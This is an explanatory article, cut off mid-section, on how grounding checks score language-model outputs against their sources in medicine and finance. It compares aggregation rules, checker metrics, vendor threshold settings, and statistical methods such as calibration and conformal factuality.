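# Grounding, entailment and fabrication thresholds for language-model outputs in medicine and finance

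## What a grounding check measures and what a threshold does

A grounding check compares a language model's output with its source, the text the output should be based on, and gives the output a score, usually between 0 and 1. The source may be a transcript, a patient record, a drug label or a filing. A grounding threshold is the lowest score at which a system releases the output. Two typical uses are software that drafts a doctor's note from a recorded consultation and an assistant that answers questions about a company's filings or a fund's charges.

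Grounding checks are needed in medicine and finance because a wrong detail can do great damage and looks just like a right one. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wrong dose or drug interaction can lead directly to a life-threatening outcome, and that patients often lack the knowledge to notice. Careful reading by professionals is also a weak safeguard. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) likens finding a subtle error in a long clinical text to finding a needle in a haystack. In finance, an answer can give a figure from the wrong year, or with the wrong scale or sign, and still read well. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) notes that such an error becomes hard to trace once it has entered a spreadsheet or a risk report.

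### Grounding, entailment and truth

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she takes amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, and neither mentions a dose, but the draft note reads "amlodipine 10 mg daily". The transcript supports the drug but not the dose, so the dose is a fabrication. If she had said 5 mg, the note would also contradict the transcript. If she had complained of swollen ankles and the note left that out, that would be an omission. In finance, an assistant might give a fund's annual fee as 0.54% when the prospectus says 0.45%, which is a contradiction. If the answer also leaves out the exit charge on the next line of the prospectus, that is an omission.

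A source entails a claim when the claim must be true if the source is true. Researchers who build checkers use a looser definition, which requires only that a typical reader of the source would conclude that the claim is most likely true. Entailment is not symmetric. "She takes 5 mg of amlodipine every morning" entails "she takes amlodipine", but not the reverse. A claim that the source neither entails nor contradicts is usually labelled "neutral" or "not enough evidence". The invented dose is in this category, unlike the misstated fee, so a checker that looks only for contradictions will pass the dose.

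*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a working test: putting "According to P" in front of the claim, where P is the source passage, and asking whether a generic listener would agree. In one example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. The claim that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although the passage never gives his age. Grounding therefore allows inference, including arithmetic. It also depends on when the claim is made, because "died over 15 years ago" has no fixed meaning without a date of speaking.

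Most of the literature calls fabrication "hallucination", which can mean either text that conflicts with what is known about the world or text that departs from its input. A grounding check measures only departure from the input. *FaithBench* (2024) illustrates the difference with a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odorless is true, but it is a hallucination in the input-based sense.

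So a claim can be grounded and false. If a patient stopped taking a drug last month and nobody updated the record, a note that repeats the old entry passes the check. Last year's fee also passes if the source is last year's prospectus. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that puts the Bank of Canada's policy rate at 4.25% when the retrieved figure is 5.00%, and the mismatch raises a flag. If the system had instead retrieved an old press release that gave the rate as 4.25%, the outdated answer would have passed.

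A claim can also be true and ungrounded. A clinician writing a hospital summary draws on bedside conversations missing from the record, and a check against the record alone will mark those sentences as unsupported. How often ungrounded content is true depends on the material. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which garble information in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add to it, and reports that over 90% of the additions in news summaries were wrong. That figure may not hold for current models, but it shows why developers accepted "not in the source" as a stand-in for "false".

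### The steps of a check

The check begins with the choice of source. For the amlodipine note, the source could be the transcript alone or the transcript and the patient's record, and the verdict may depend on which is used. A prescription for 10 mg in the record would ground that dose in the note even if nobody said it aloud.

Software then splits the output into claims. Much later work follows *FActScore* (2023), in which Min, Krishna and colleagues had language models write biographies, broke each one into "atomic facts" that carry one piece of information each, and had people mark whether Wikipedia supported each fact. A model's FActScore is the average share of supported facts, and ChatGPT at the time scored 58%. They scored facts rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Some products still score whole sentences. According to its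 documentation, Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, which scores an answer against up to 200 supplied passages, treats each sentence as one claim and requires the passages to entail all of it. In the documentation's example, the answer correctly names the director of *Titanic*, then says in a second sentence that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The second sentence gets no citation, although Winslet did star in the film, and the whole answer scores 0.54.

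Each smaller claim must make sense alone, so "he takes it twice a day" has to be rewritten to name the patient and the drug. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a language model had split out of 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original, but 13 (3.2%) did not make sense without their context. The answers were encyclopaedia-like texts, which are much tidier than clinical notes. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) notes that smaller claims also mean more work, because every extra claim needs its own search and its own verdict.

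For each claim, the system next looks for relevant passages, often by ranking the source's sentences by similarity of meaning and shared words, then keeping the top few. Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tuned such a search on 166 scientific claims. For 94% of them, the top five sentences included at least one that annotators had marked as evidence. For the other 6%, the evidence never reached the checker, and a checker cannot confirm a claim from passages that do not bear on it. Evidence can also be lost when passages are shortened. In the experiment behind *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), the scoring script at first kept only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage, discarding any support further down.

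The checker gives each claim a label or a number. A formula combines these into one grounding score for the output, and the system compares that score with the threshold. The threshold is a vendor's default or a value that an organisation chooses using labelled examples.

How to respond to a low score is a separate decision. The system can block the output, or release it with the doubtful claim marked so that, for example, a doctor checks a dose before signing. It can also send the claim back to the model for a rewrite and check the result again. If there is too little evidence, it can abstain, giving no answer or no verdict. Some systems act on single claims instead of the whole output and delete the sentence that failed.

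### Average and weakest claim

The formula that combines the claim scores can determine whether a note passes, even when the checker judges every claim correctly. Suppose the transcript supports 19 of the amlodipine note's 20 claims, and the other is the invented dose. A perfect checker gives 1 to each supported claim and 0 to the dose. The average is 0.95, so the note passes a threshold of 0.9 with the invented dose still in it. If the system takes the lowest claim score instead, the note scores 0 and the system blocks it.

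If one of n claims is invented and the rest are supported, the average score is 1 − 1/n, so a note with ten or more claims passes a threshold of 0.9. A note with eight claims, one of them invented, would average 0.875 and fail. Averaging is therefore more lenient towards longer notes, for no clinical reason. It also gives every claim the same weight, an assumption that Min and colleagues state for FActScore. This may be harmless for facts in a biography, but in a medical note it means that a drug dose counts no more than the day of the appointment.

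*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a study of automatic checks on news summaries, shows the same effect with realistic scores. Its example summary has three sentences, which score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The mean is 0.67, and without the unsupported third sentence it would be 0.985. Yet across six collections of summaries, using the mean gave a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, against 68.8% for the minimum. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good ones passed.

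Taking the minimum did worse because checkers make mistakes, and under that rule one wrongly failed claim fails the whole note. If a checker wrongly fails 2% of supported claims, independently of one another, the rule would block a flawless 20-claim note with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Balanced accuracy also gives missed fabrications and false alarms equal weight, which suits a benchmark of news summaries better than a medication list.

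Several designs fall between the two rules or near the strict end. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* uses a logical AND, so a statement counts as supported only if all of its parts do. One of the scores in *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) depends only on the least supported sentence. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (2025) compares several kinds of mean on answers that mix correct and invented sentences. The harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply, performed best. Taking the maximum worked badly, as expected, since it scores the whole answer by its best sentence.

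Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, combine a graded score with a fixed cutoff. Each claim's score is the strongest support found anywhere in the source minus the strongest contradiction. Their system takes the geometric mean of these scores, but flags the whole output if any claim scores zero or lower. On one set of news summaries, the method caught 96% to 100% of the unfaithful ones, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. A single entailment check on the whole text caught 52%, and 83% of its flags were correct. Oukelmoun and colleagues attribute the single check's misses to local errors being "averaged away", but their method also searched the source differently, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

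None of these formulas detects omissions, because they all start from the claims in the output. A note with a single supported sentence scores a perfect 1. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in FActScore, which a model can raise by writing less. To find the missing ankle complaint, a checker has to list the important points in the source and look for each one in the note.

### Measuring a checker

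Whether a checker works is a matter of counting. The table below follows 1,000 invented notes, 50 of which contain a fabrication.

| | Checker flags the note | Checker releases the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note contains a fabrication | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Note contains none | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of notes with a fabrication, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of notes with a fabrication that the checker flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean notes that it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 40 of 135, or about 30%. A doctor who reviews the flagged notes will find no fabrication in about seven out of ten, and may soon stop looking. Among the released notes, 10 of 865 contain a fabrication.

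Plain accuracy misleads when fabrication is rare. This checker classifies 895 of 1,000 notes correctly, while one that releases every note classifies 950 correctly but catches no fabrications. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, corrects for this. It is 0.43 for this checker and 0 for the one that never flags. With three labels, researchers often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. On the 2,035 claims that Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues assembled for their main test, answering "not enough evidence" every time yields 50.4% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.22.

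F1 has its own weakness, because it changes with the base rate. If the same checker, with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, runs on a set of notes of which 35% contain a fabrication, its precision rises to 81% and its F1 to 0.81. An F1 score from a benchmark with many errors is therefore a poor predictor of how the checker will perform in a clinic where errors are rare.

All these figures apply to one threshold. A stricter one might catch 45 of the 50 fabrications and flag 190 clean notes instead of 95, which would cut precision to 19%. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the checker ranks a randomly drawn fabricated note as worse than a randomly drawn clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A high AUROC means that a good threshold may exist, but not which threshold it is.

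### The main families of checker

An entailment classifier reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral. These classifiers became practical with large training sets, above all the 570,000 human-written sentence pairs released with *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Early attempts to use them on summaries did little better than guessing. Laban and colleagues traced this to input length, since the classifiers had learned from single sentences and were now given whole articles. In their three-sentence example, the classifier gave the complete summary an entailment probability of 0.91 even though it contained an unsupported sentence. They instead scored every source sentence against every summary sentence, kept the highest score for each summary sentence,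 and averaged those scores. With one classifier, this raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With another, trained on more varied data, the whole-text method already reached 72.1% and splitting both texts into sentences brought no improvement, so the change matters most for weaker classifiers.

In the trial by Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues, an entailment classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.316, against 0.794 for the best of three small language models that worked from the same retrieved sentences. Much of the gap comes from how they combined the classifier's scores. They ignored the neutral probability and compared only support with contradiction, so even a small probability of either could decide the verdict, and the classifier recognised just 47 of the 1,025 claims that lacked evidence. It was about as accurate as the language models on the part of the test where every claim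 was either supported or contradicted. Missing claims that lack evidence is still a serious failure for a grounding check, because an invented dose is a claim of that kind.

An LLM judge is a general language model with a prompt that contains the claim, the passages and instructions for the verdict. It needs no special training, and it can combine evidence from several sentences and return finer labels. The judge in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, chose between supported, partial, contradicted and unsupported, and was instructed to mark a claim as partial if any element went beyond the passages. Rerunning the same requests changed 10% to 14% of the verdicts, so a note close to the threshold might pass on one run and fail on the next. Judges also differ in the kinds of errors they make. Qwen3, the best model in the trial by Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues,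 wrongly approved only 35 of the 1,025 claims without evidence but withheld approval from about a third of the supported ones. Errors can also cancel out in a total. The automated version of FActScore came within two percentage points of the human score for a model, but Min and colleagues warn that it is imperfect on individual facts, and a system that decides whether to release a particular note depends on those individual verdicts.

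Exact matching suits claims that consist of a number with a known place in the source. VeriFin, built by Hall and colleagues, works on company filings in XBRL, a format that tags each figure with its concept, period and unit. It looks up the figures that a question calls for, takes the formula from the filing or a standard definition, recomputes the result and compares it with the model's answer, allowing for rounding of half a unit in the last reported digit. For instance, Apple's operating expenses for 2025 must equal research costs of $34,550 million plus selling and administrative costs of $27,601 million, or $62,151 million. The verdict is "verified", "violated" or, if a figure or formula is missing, "abstain". On one model's answers to 600 such questions, an LLM judge accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 correct ones, while VeriFin accepted no wrong answers and 304 correct ones. However,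 the method has a narrow range of uses. Standard tags cover only some of the lines in real statements, as *FinVerBench* (2026) notes, and an error of 0.5% in a $100 million item can be about as small as the rounding. Free text about a patient rarely has such tags.

The remaining family uses signals from inside a model. Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states, as it processes text. A small classifier, or probe, can learn which patterns in these numbers accompany unsupported content. Earlier probes used the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, which rules out commercial models whose internals are closed. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses a separate "observer" model instead. The observer processes the source, the question and the finished answer, and a probe converts its middle-layer hidden states, averaged over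 the answer, into one probability of fabrication. On 2,700 test answers the AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the observer. Asking the smallest observer directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave 0.661, and an off-the-shelf entailment checker gave 0.663. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on 15,090 labelled answers from the same collection. Better ranking also did not guarantee better decisions, since at a fixed threshold of 0.5 the best probe had an F1 of 0.763, below the 0.792 of a rival detector with a lower AUROC. The probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 on answers from the two language models that fabricated in only about one answer in ten, compared with 35% of answers across the collection.

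## Product documents: the thresholds that commercial checks offer

An organisation that does not want to build its own checker can rent one, often from the company that already runs its language model. The threshold is then a setting in the vendor's product, and the vendor's documentation is often the only guide to choosing it.

### Amazon: two scores and two tiers

Amazon Bedrock is a service that gives businesses access to language models hosted by Amazon. Customers can place filters called guardrails between the model and the user, including a grounding check. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the current user guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains that the check takes the source, the user's question and the answer, and returns two scores. The grounding score drops if the answer changes or adds to the source, and the relevance score drops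 if the answer does not address the question. For example, if the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan and the user asks for Japan's, "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but ungrounded, while "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant.

For each score, the customer sets a minimum, or threshold, from 0 to 0.99 and chooses an action. A threshold of 1 is invalid because it would block everything. "Block" replaces a failing answer with a message the customer has written, and "none" lets the answer through but still reports the result. According to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, a reference page for programmers, the report includes the score and the threshold. A bank could therefore use "none" for a few weeks to see which answers a threshold of 0.8 would have blocked before it starts blocking.

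The source can have up to 100,000 characters, the question 1,000 and the answer 5,000. The transcript of an ordinary consultation fits, but many annual reports do not, so the customer has to select passages from them first. The answer limit is roughly 800 words. A longer hospital summary has to be checked in pieces, and the customer must decide how to combine the scores.

The check's "tier" can also change the score an answer gets. The Classic tier lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The Standard tier accepts reasoning and conversational phrasing, and scores different wordings of the same point more consistently. If a prospectus gives a fund's annual fee as 0.45% and an assistant tells a customer that this is $45 on $10,000, Classic should lower the score because the prospectus does not state the $45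 figure. Standard should penalize the answer less. AWS calls a threshold of 0.7 "a reasonable starting point" for both scores when the Standard tier is used for conversation or reasoning.

AWS advises customers who change tier to retest their thresholds on their own data. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* adds that a customer might stay on Classic if it tuned its thresholds there and has not retested them, and recommends starting any migration with less critical uses. Neither page suggests how many examples to test or what error rate to aim for. A tier can also change by accident, because updating a guardrail without specifying the tier resets it to Classic, the default. The threshold would still be 0.7, but the check would be stricter about inference.

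### Amazon's banking example

The user guide gives an example about bank charges. The five-line source includes a $10 monthly fee for a checking account, a 1% charge for international transfers and a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments. A customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card, and the assistant replies that it is 23.99%.

The source gives 23.99% as the rate for late payments and does not state a transaction charge for credit cards, so the answer is relevant but ungrounded. A check that only looked for matching numbers would still pass it, because the figure appears in the source. If the customer had asked about charges on a checking account and the assistant had correctly quoted the late-payment rate, the answer would have been grounded but irrelevant, and only the relevance score could have caught it.

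AWS ran a version of this example in its launch announcement, *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024), with thresholds of 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance. The guardrail blocked the answer about the transaction charge for low grounding, which shows only that this answer scored below 0.85. A bank would also need to know how many correct answers about its fees score below 0.85, which a single demonstration cannot show.

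AWS also says in the announcement that a customer-facing application in finance "may need a high threshold due to lower tolerance for inaccurate content". This is sensible advice, but AWS does not attach a number to it or offer evidence for 0.85 or any other value in finance. The only performance figure is AWS's claim that its guardrails filter over 75% of hallucinated responses in summarization and retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents fetched for the question. AWS does not give the threshold used or the share of good answers blocked. Without that share, the claim means little, because a filter that blocked every answer would catch 100% of hallucinations.

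### Google: a threshold for citations

Google Cloud's grounding check lets customers set a citation threshold, which controls how confident the system must be before it cites a passage in support of a sentence. The default is 0.6, and a higher value produces fewer but stronger citations. The check returns citations and a support score between 0 and 1 but does not block anything, so the customer's own software has to handle the results. The documentation does not recommend a minimum support score.

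As the *Titanic* answer showed, one wrong detail leaves a whole sentence ungrounded. The support score "loosely approximates" the share of claims that the passages support, so it behaves like an average. The amlodipine note, with 19 of its 20 claims supported, should therefore score about 0.95 despite the invented dose.

Another answer in the documentation scores 0.95 with no fabrication. It states that the film was based on a sinking that killed 1,500 people, where the passage has "over 1,500", and the check provides citations for both of its sentences. So a short, sound answer and a long note with a dangerous error can both score 0.95. An optional setting returns a separate score for each sentence, which could let a clinic hold back any note with a low-scoring sentence. The check exempts sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Here is what I found."

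### Microsoft: a choice of domain

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, which documents a check in its Azure cloud service, describes no threshold that a customer can set. The customer chooses a domain, "Medical" or "Generic" (the default), and a task, summarization or question answering. The domain changes the detector's sensitivity and how it handles specialist terms, but Microsoft does not publish how much the sensitivity changes or in which direction.

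Microsoft built the detector, an entailment classifier, by fine-tuning a language model. Microsoft's *Quickstart*, a guide for programmers, lists the detector's outputs as a yes-or-no verdict, the ungrounded passages, and the proportion of the text that is ungrounded. A proportion of 0 is the best result and 1 the worst, the reverse of Amazon's and Google's scores. A slower mode adds an explanation of each finding.

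An optional Microsoft feature, still in preview, rewrites the text to match the source. In a medical example, the patient is Kevin in the summary but Jane in the record, and the feature changes Kevin to Jane. In a finance example, a user asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." This agrees with the source but omits the date, so a reader in a later year would take an old rate for the current one. Microsoft does advise customers in finance to use the most recent sources.

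### OpenAI: a threshold that works in reverse

OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a check in the company's guardrails library for developers, in which an LLM judge searches a store of the customer's documents and returns a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The suggested threshold is 0.7, the same as Amazon's, but the two scores have opposite meanings. *Merge*, a revision of the library's source code, describes OpenAI's score as confidence "that the input is hallucinated". The check therefore blocks an answer when the judge is at least 0.7 confident that something in it is fabricated, and raising the threshold blocks fewer answers. This reading fits OpenAI's advice to move towards 0.8 or 0.9 to avoid borderline flags, and towards 0.6 to catch subtler errors.

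The judge's instructions are to flag a text if any factual claim in it is contradicted or unsupported, so one invented dose should be enough to flag a note of any length. The confidence is a number that the language model writes, and OpenAI reports no test of whether 70% of answers marked 0.7 are fabricated. If the judge's reply is malformed, the library records the answer as not flagged, with a confidence of 0 and an error message. OpenAI calls this a "safe default", but it would be safer for a clinic to hold the note back, and its software would have to watch for the error message to do so. The library blocks flagged answers by default, though developers can turn this off and handle those answers themselves.

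Of the four companies, only OpenAI includes a full test of its check in its documentation. The company wrote 300 statements to compare with 15 financial filings from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford. Half were contradicted or unsupported, and the rest were supported or made no checkable claim. With the default judge, GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC was 0.876. At the setting that caught at least 95% of the bad statements, 79% of the flags were correct, which means the check wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the acceptable statements. In a bank where far fewer than half of all answers are wrong, a smaller share of the flags would be correct.

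OpenAI reports precision at chosen levels of sensitivity but omits the thresholds that produced them, so readers cannot tell how the check performs at 0.7. For the larger GPT-4.1, precision was 78.5% whether the check had to catch 80%, 90% or 95% of the bad statements, probably because the judge uses only a few distinct confidence values. If so, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 might change nothing. The default judge's AUROC fell from 0.914 with three filings to 0.802 with 105 megabytes of financial documents, so a threshold that a bank tests on a small collection may perform worse as the collection grows.

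### Healthcare products

Microsoft also sells a healthcare agent service that hospitals and insurers use to build chatbots for patients and staff. Microsoft's *Built-in Health Safeguards* lists two checks on every generated answer. One assesses the "clinical entailment" between the answer and its evidence, and the other verifies that medical billing and diagnosis codes are genuine. Both are on by default and managed by the platform, but Microsoft documents no threshold for either.

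Microsoft's *Transparency Note* describes an adjustable relevance threshold, which the service uses to choose the passages the model will answer from. The default is 0.5, and customers can raise it to 0.8 or 0.9. If a hospital raises it, the model receives fewer, more relevant passages, but the check on the finished answer does not become stricter.

In Microsoft's own evaluation, healthcare professionals put medical questions to four chatbots, three of which used established sources such as the FDA and the MSD Manuals. The professionals found "a low frequency of ungrounded information" when the chatbots used those sources, but Microsoft does not give the frequency. It warns that the safeguards "aren't foolproof" and makes customers responsible for measuring ungrounded content in their own systems.

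Microsoft announced some of its other clinical checks as private previews, open only to approved customers. It lists one that looks for fabrications and also for omissions, which none of the scoring formulas above cover, but gives no method or results. Another, described on Microsoft's *clinical safeguards* page, looks for conflicts inside a single document. In its example, a scan report mentions a gallbladder that surgeons had removed six weeks earlier. This check needs no source, so an invented dose that fits the rest of the note would pass.

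Abridge, whose software drafts notes from recorded consultations, gives a fuller account of its design in *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from August 2025. It uses two ratings instead of a single score. The first sorts each claim into one of five categories: directly supported, a reasonable inference, a questionable inference, unmentioned, or contradicted. If a doctor and patient discuss metformin and blood-sugar tests and the note mentions diabetes, the mention counts as a reasonable inference, even if nobody said the word. Amazon's Classic tier would give the same note a lower score. The second rating grades an unsupported claim as minimal, moderate or major according to the harm it could do, so a wrong dose is rated as more serious than a wrong appointment day.

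A language model that Abridge trained on more than 50,000 examples checks the draft note and explains its findings. A second system then corrects or deletes each flagged claim, or dismisses the finding as a false alarm. In the white paper's example, a patient says he takes Prozac, then corrects himself to Lexapro, and the system changes Prozac to Lexapro in the draft. The doctor reviews the note before it enters the record. Hospitals cannot set a threshold, and the white paper does not specify whether a questionable inference is enough to trigger a correction.

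Abridge reports that its detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims in an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. The company gives no false-alarm rate for either. The 97% figure covers only detection, and the second system can still dismiss a correct finding, so the share of errors removed from notes may be lower.

### Why equal numbers are not equal standards

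| Product | What the number measures | Effect of raising it | Maker's default or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, grounding threshold | Lowest acceptable grounding score for an answer | Blocks more answers | Start at 0.7 for conversation and reasoning on the Standard tier |
| Google Cloud, citation threshold | Confidence needed to cite a passage for a sentence | Fewer, stronger citations | 0.6 |
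| OpenAI, confidence threshold | Confidence that an answer contains a fabrication | Blocks fewer answers | Start at 0.7 |
| Microsoft, healthcare relevance threshold | Relevance of the passages given to the model | Fewer passages reach the model | 0.5 |

If a bank used both Amazon's and OpenAI's checks and required every hallucination threshold to be at least 0.9, the rule would make Amazon's check stricter and OpenAI's more lenient. The bank also could not convert one setting into the other by subtracting it from 1. An OpenAI threshold of 0.3 is not equivalent to an Amazon threshold of 0.7, because different models produce the two scores and neither company has shown what error rate goes with a given value.

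Besides the threshold number, a policy therefore has to specify the product, the tier or domain, the judge model and the rule for combining claims. A change to any of these is a reason to test again. The product documents are good evidence on these points because the makers know how their own settings work. However, Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison*, a competitor's test of several of these checks on drug information, notes that Amazon and Google do not disclose what is inside their checks. None of the makers publishes its check's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at the threshold it recommends, so a hospital or bank has to measure both on its own labelled answers.

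## Statistical theory: how to choose a threshold and what it can guarantee

A hospital that starts with a vendor's threshold of 0.7 still needs a criterion for adjusting it. It can weigh the harm of releasing a fabrication against the harm of blocking a supported claim, and set the threshold where the two balance. It can also choose an error rate it will tolerate and use labelled examples to find a threshold that meets it.

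### The cost of each kind of error

Let p be the probability that a claim is fabricated, C_F the cost of releasing a fabrication and C_B the cost of blocking a supported claim. Releasing the claim has an expected cost of p × C_F, because it does harm only if the claim is fabricated. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_B, because it loses something only if the claim is supported. The system should block when the first cost is greater than the second, which rearranges to:

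p > C_B / (C_B + C_F)

If releasing an invented dose is 50 times as bad as blocking a correct one, the system should block any dose whose chance of being wrong is above 1/51, or about 2%. It would therefore block a dose that has a 97% chance of being right. For the day of the next appointment, a ratio of 4 may be more realistic, which gives a cut-off of 20%. A single threshold for the whole note cannot suit both claims. To set the cut-off for doses, the hospital has to decide how many correct doses it would block to stop one invented dose. It does not have to put a price on harm, because only the ratio matters.

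Having a doctor review the claim costs R whether or not the claim is fabricated. If the doctor always reaches the right verdict, review has a lower expected cost than release when p is above R / C_F. If the doctor notices only half of the fabrications, the benefit of review halves and the cut-off doubles.

The rule treats each claim separately. In a note with 20 claims, each with a 1.9% probability of being fabricated, every claim passes the 2% cut-off. If the errors are independent, the chance that the note contains at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.981²⁰, or about 32%.

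### Why a raw score is not a probability

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of the claims the checker gives a 2% probability of fabrication, about 2 in 100 must actually be fabricated. Ranking claims well is not enough, because halving every probability leaves the AUROC unchanged but moves claims scored between 2% and 4% below a 2% cut-off.

Most grounding scores, including Google's support score and OpenAI's confidence, do not have this property. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) shows that an uncalibrated confidence threshold does not in general limit the share of fabrications among released answers. The paper proposes a sequential test that checks, as sampled answers accumulate, whether the system can keep the hallucination rate below a chosen limit. The test stops early on inputs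 where this is impossible.

The probes of Rathmayr and colleagues produce a probability of fabrication. On their test answers, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, was 0.073 to 0.088. A gap of seven to nine percentage points makes little difference to decisions at a cut-off of 50%, but it is about four times as large as a cut-off of 2%.

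Even a perfectly calibrated score becomes miscalibrated when the base rate changes. Suppose 35% of answers in a collection contain a fabrication, and a score of 0.5 there correctly means a 50% probability of one. The odds of fabrication for an average answer are 35 to 65, or 0.54, and a score of 0.5 raises them to 1, multiplying them by about 1.9. In a clinic where 5% of answers contain a fabrication, the same factor raises the odds from 0.053 to about 0.1, so a score of 0.5 means a probability of about 9%.

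An organisation can fix this by recalibrating, which means labelling a sample of its own outputs and fitting a curve that converts each score into the observed frequency of fabrication. Low cut-offs need many labels. If 10 of 500 claims with similar scores are fabricated, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 3.7%, so the hospital still cannot tell whether those claims are above or below the cut-off.

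### Rare fabrications and false flags

A low base rate reduces precision, as in the earlier example of 1,000 notes, and the base rate for single sentences is lower still. In an audit of AI-written notes discussed later, 1.47% of sentences were fabricated. At that rate, 10,000 sentences of clinical notes would include 147 fabrications. Suppose a checker catches 90% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of supported sentences. The table compares its results on these notes with its results on a test set that is half fabricated.

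| | Clinical notes | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated sentences | 147 | 5,000 |
| Supported sentences | 9,853 | 5,000 |
| Correct flags | 132 | 4,500 |
| False flags | 493 | 250 |
| Precision | 21% | 95% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a sentence is fabricated by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.90/0.05 = 18. In the clinical notes, this raises the odds from 0.015 to 0.27, a probability of 21%. In the test set, it raises them from 1 to 18, a probability of 95%. For half of the flags on the clinical notes to be correct, the multiplier would have to be 67, so a checker with 90% sensitivity could wrongly flag no more than about 1.3% of supported sentences.

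Flags on real summaries are also often wrong. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a checker to flag unsupported sentences in AI-written medical summaries from five collections. Between 4.4% and 8.5% of the sentences were unsupported. The checker caught 83% to 95% of these and flagged 8% to 24% of all sentences, which implies that about a fifth to a half of its flags were correct.

A threshold with low precision can still be the right choice. If blocking a supported sentence carries a loss of 1 and releasing a fabrication carries a loss of 50, the 147 fabrications produce a total loss of 7,350 without a checker. With one, the total is 1,243, from the 15 fabrications it misses and the 493 supported sentences it wrongly flags. But if releasing a fabrication is only 3 times as bad as blocking a supported sentence, the checker raises the total loss from 441 to 538. These calculations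 assume that staff act on every flag.

### The rule of three

When fabrication is rare, a test can find no errors by chance, so a clean result only puts an upper bound on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n it is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. For example, if a check of 300 notes finds no errors, the upper bound is about 1%.

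The health-software company Pieces Technologies once advertised a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000. To show a rate that low, a tester needs about 300,000 outputs without an error. If one error turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 474,000 outputs in total.

The rule assumes that reviewers find every error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the notes are independent, and 300 notes by one doctor about similar patients carry less information than 300 from across the hospital. The same arithmetic applies to sensitivity, so a checker that catches all 30 fabrications in a test could still miss about 10% of fabrications in use.

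### Conformal factuality step by step

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a way to set a threshold that works with any score, calibrated or not. It adapts conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to attach a known error rate to a model's outputs. The user chooses an error target, α, and the method removes doubtful claims so that everything left in an answer is correct with probability at least 1 − α. "Correct" means that a reference text entails every remaining claim. In a grounding check, the reference text is the source.

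With 99 calibration answers and an error target of 10%, the steps are as follows.

1. Split each answer into claims. A checker scores every claim, with higher scores for better support, and people label every claim as supported or not.
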